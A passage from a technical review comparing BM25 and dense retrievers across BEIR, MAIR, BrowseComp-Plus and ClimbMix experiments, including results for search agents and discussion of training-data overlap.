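Their training collection, OpenInstIR, combines 41 million query-document pairs from 69 public search tasks, including about 110,000 pairs from FEVER and 809 from SciFact. It has training data from eight of the 11 BEIR datasets in the comparison. The pairs come from the training splits, so they should not include the test queries. But training on them still exposes a model to each dataset's style of query and kind of document, and BEIR was designed to test models without that exposure.

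A newer benchmark, MAIR, offers a partial check. Sun and colleagues consider it less affected by overlap and selected 38 of its tasks, including legal, medical and code search. The table shows each model's lead over BM25 on both benchmarks, with MAIR scored by top-1 accuracy.

| | Training data, as listed by Sun and colleagues | Lead on BEIR | Lead on MAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | MS MARCO | +5.2 | −2.5 |
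| GTR-large | MS MARCO | +5.6 | −0.7 |
| E5-large | unknown | +6.8 | +2.1 |
| BGE-large | training data from an embedding benchmark | +9.4 | +3.3 |
| E5-Mistral | texts generated by a language model | +13.3 | +10.7 |

Every model has a smaller lead on MAIR than on BEIR, probably mostly because MAIR has harder tasks and uses a different measure. Overlap between training data and BEIR would also shrink the lead, but the models without BEIR training data lose at least as much. Contriever and GTR, whose labelled training data came from MS MARCO, lose 6 to 8 points, and E5-large and BGE-large, which trained on BEIR data, lose 5 to 6. E5-Mistral keeps nearly all of its lead, so its advantage does not seem to depend on BEIR.

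The overlap is hard to check directly. Xie (2026) notes in *OpenEmbed* that industry labs do not release the full post-training data of their leading multimodal embedding models, which handle images as well as text.

Several of MAIR's tasks use claims as queries. On SciFact, E5-Mistral ranks a correct document first for 67% of the claims, compared with 53% for BM25. E5-Mistral also scores higher on medical claims (71.0% to 67.4%), but BM25 scores higher on claims about numbers (86.9% to 83.8%). Each set has only about a hundred claims, so the last two differences are too small to be reliable. E5-Mistral's large lead on FEVER therefore does not carry over to every kind of claim.

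Sun and colleagues also directly tested whether variety in the training data helps on unfamiliar tasks. Their system, ZeroGR, uses generative retrieval, in which a language model writes a short identifier for the document it predicts is relevant instead of comparing vectors. They first trained its components on MS MARCO alone, then added question answering, BEIR's training sets, other embedding tasks and finally all of OpenInstIR. Accuracy on tasks absent from all of these sets rose at each step. The model that writes practice queries for each new collection also became more flexible. When trained on MS MARCO alone, it wrote queries of about eight words whatever the task.

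### A research agent with a fixed web corpus

A search system may now serve an AI agent, a language model that searches repeatedly and decides what to look for next after each result. *BrowseComp-Plus* tests how much the retriever matters to such an agent by keeping the web pages and questions fixed.

The questions come from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 hard questions with short answers. OpenAI's o3 model looked for web pages that support each answer, and 14 students spent over 400 hours checking them. They kept 830 questions for which the pages supported every clue. To add misleading pages, the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries and collected the Google results. The final corpus has 100,195 pages, averaging 5,179 words each.

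Each search returns the first 512 tokens of five pages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the percentage of marked evidence pages that the agent retrieved. The first row is a test without an agent, in which the system uses the whole question as the query and returns 100 pages.

| Agent | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Evidence found, BM25 | Evidence found, Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
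|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one search | – | – | 4.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 16.4 | 36.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3 | 36.8 | 21.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.7 | 42.9 | 35.5 | 52.6 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 56.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 61.7 | 79.0 |

Every agent does better with the dense retriever. With GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, it more than doubles the share of correct answers.

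Agents that write their own queries make up for much of BM25's weakness, though. With BM25, GPT-5 searched 23 times per question and received at most about 116 pages, close to the 100 from the single search. These pages contained 61.7% of the evidence, compared with 4.7% for the single search. With Qwen3-Embedding, a similar number of pages raised the share from 47.7% to 79.0%. The dense retriever finds ten times as much evidence as BM25 in a single search, but only 1.3 times as much when GPT-5 writes the queries. A plausible reason is that the questions describe their subject through several clues without naming it, so BM25 has few distinctive words to match until the agent guesses a name and searches for it.

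More searching also raises BM25's score relative to the dense retriever's when the agent stays the same. At low effort, gpt-oss-20B makes about two searches per question and answers 4.1% correctly with BM25 and 13.4% with Qwen3-Embedding. At high effort, it makes more than 20 searches and answers 21.1% and 34.6% correctly. The BM25 score rises from about a third of the Qwen3-Embedding score to about three fifths, although the gap widens from 9.3 to 13.5 points.

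Most of the remaining errors come from retrieval, at least for GPT-4.1, which answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when it received all the evidence pages.

#### Adding general web pages

The researchers then added pages from FineWeb-edu, a collection of educational web text, bringing the corpus to 9,771,311 pages. They describe this as about ten times larger, but by their own counts it is 98 times larger. The single-search test again gave evidence recall in the first 100 results:

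| | 100,195 pages | 9.8 million pages |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 4.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 47.7 | 37.6 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 43.6 | 30.7 |

Qwen3-Embedding finds ten times as much evidence as BM25 in the small corpus and less than five times as much in the large one. The accuracy gap also narrowed for Qwen3-32B, a weak agent that averages less than one search per question. Its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25 and fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with Qwen3-Embedding. The test did not include stronger agents. Sphere is more than 90 times larger than the large corpus, so these figures can't show which retriever would do better at that size.

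### Document length and the wording of agents' queries

Other tests with agents favour BM25, perhaps partly because they prepare the documents differently. *SAGE* (2026), another benchmark for research agents, found that BM25 consistently outperformed dense retrievers built on large language models, such as gte-Qwen2-7B-Instruct. It points out that in BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-Embedding encoded only the first 4,096 tokens of pages that average 6,733, while BM25 indexed the full text. Ignoring the end of a long page can remove noise if the answer comes early, as it often does in BrowseComp-Plus. For 86.5% of the questions, at least one correct page gives the answer within its first 512 tokens.

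*SAGE* also reports that agents in BrowseComp-Plus wrote queries in natural language, while *SAGE*'s own agents tended to write keywords. Keyword queries suit BM25, but a dense model trained mainly on whole questions may have had few of them in its training data.

*Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) examined why BM25 does poorly on BrowseComp-Plus's whole pages. When the researchers split the pages into passages and let a gpt-oss-20B agent open full pages on request, the agent did better with BM25 than with Qwen3-Embedding-8B on all three quality measures, by 12 to 14 points on two of them. They also tried many values of BM25's settings k1 and b. The usual b of 0.4 lowers the scores of long texts only slightly, which matters little for passages of equal length but much more for web pages. BM25's deficit in the original test therefore seems to come partly from its set-up. Sharifymoghaddam,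 Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, cite a similar finding from Pi-Serini, a search agent that performed strongly on BrowseComp-Plus with well-configured BM25 and longer lists of results.

Dense retrievers can also be adapted to agents. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) describes AgentIR-4B, which encodes an agent's written reasoning together with its query. It was trained on generated examples of agents at work. The reasoning adds context to a short query such as a bare name, much as the invented documents in GAR and HUMANE add words for BM25.

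### Searching half a billion web documents

NVIDIA assembled ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million documents (about 400 billion tokens), to train language models. Several studies in 2026 used it as a search corpus. Unlike the pages in BrowseComp-Plus, its documents were not chosen to fit the test questions.

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues adapted 423 questions from four existing datasets and verified that ClimbMix contains the evidence for each. Agents wrote their own queries and searched ClimbMix using only BM25. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with search.

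| Source of the questions | GPT-6.1 Sol, no search | With BM25 | Gemma 4 31B, no search | With BM25 | Qwen 3.5 9B, no search | With BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (80) | 52.5 | 85.0 | 16.3 | 27.5 | 5.0 | 16.3 |
| DeepSearchQA (71) | 70.4 | 90.1 | 23.9 | 38.0 | 12.7 | 39.4 |
| Total Recall QA (68) | 86.8 | 94.1 | 50.0 | 66.2 | 39.7 | 57.4 |
| HotpotQA (204) | 89.7 | 94.6 | 36.8 | 65.7 | 27.5 | 70.1 |

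With BM25, the strongest model answers 85% to 95% of the questions correctly, but it already knows many of the answers, so the HotpotQA scores are weak evidence about search. The 32-point gain on the BrowseComp-Plus questions shows that BM25 remains useful at this scale. When GPT-6.1 Sol received the supporting documents, it correctly answered 32 of the 34 questions it had missed, so better retrieval could still help.

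*CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) searched the same documents with dense retrieval. AgentIR-4B finds 300 passages, a ColBERT model reorders them, and the agent receives only the most relevant snippet from each of the top passages. On 57 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.4 answered 68.4% correctly with this system and 56.1% with OpenResearcher, which ranks passages by the dense scores alone. Vuong and colleagues did not test BM25. Their 68.4% is not comparable with the 85.0% above because the questions and the language models differ.

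With GPT-5.4, CORE leads OpenResearcher by 3.5 points on 100,000 documents, 8.6 on 6 million Wikipedia articles and 12.3 on ClimbMix. The lead may widen because single vectors become less precise as a corpus grows, so a reranker helps more. But the questions also change between corpora, the 12.3-point lead amounts to seven questions, and the two systems manage the agent's context differently.

#### Keyword and dense search on the same passages

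Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, built both kinds of index over ClimbMix for a competition in which systems write reports with citations. They split the collection into 921.9 million passages, slightly more than Sphere's 906 million, though most of theirs are longer. Their dense model, a small Jina model trained further on agents' searches, outputs 256 numbers per passage. The search index compresses each vector to 32 bytes, so the vectors take up about 30 GB, compared with 2.8 TB for Sphere's at full precision. Such heavy compression could hurt searches for rare names, but they did not compare it with exact search over the full corpus.

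One agent chose between separate keyword and dense search tools, and another received a single list of both retrievers' results, merged by reciprocal-rank fusion. The agent with the merged list covered more of the most important points in one of three official evaluations (0.892 against 0.824, on 17 topics) and was about level in the other two, but none of these differences was statistically significant. It needed 14.4% fewer searches.

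To collect searches as training examples for their dense model, Zendel and colleagues also ran one agent with only keyword search and another with only dense search on all 119 topics. This is nearly the experiment needed to compare the two methods on a corpus of Sphere's size, but they did not report how good the agents' answers were.

Another team in the competition relied on BM25 alone. In *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini turns each topic into up to seven BM25 queries, including two to four invented evidence passages. The system removes near-duplicates before merging the results, because an estimated 39.6% of ClimbMix's documents have a duplicate and, as on Sphere, several copies of one page can fill a short list.

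### Losses that remain and tests not yet repeated

Narrow training explains most of DPR's losses on BEIR. Models trained on broader data that, like DPR, encode each text as a single vector now beat BM25 on FEVER, SciFact, TREC-COVID and Quora, although their lead on SciFact is small. Part of that success may come from training on these same datasets.

BM25 keeps an advantage when a rare word identifies the right text. Newer dense models match its average score on EntityQuestions but find fewer answer strings for the rarest entities in PopQA, and they failed on LIMIT's lists of people's likes. They also still have trouble with very short or uneven documents, as Touché-2020 shows.

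The two large web tests from 2021 and 2022 are harder to update because the BrowseComp-Plus and ClimbMix studies use questions for research agents. They do not cover Sphere's claims and slot-filling queries or SIDE's search for the page that a Wikipedia editor cited. Many of the Sphere and SIDE queries name an obscure subject, and each system had to find the evidence without an agent that could search again. A direct retest would run a current embedding model and BM25 on Sphere with the KILT queries and give both sets of passages to the same reader model.
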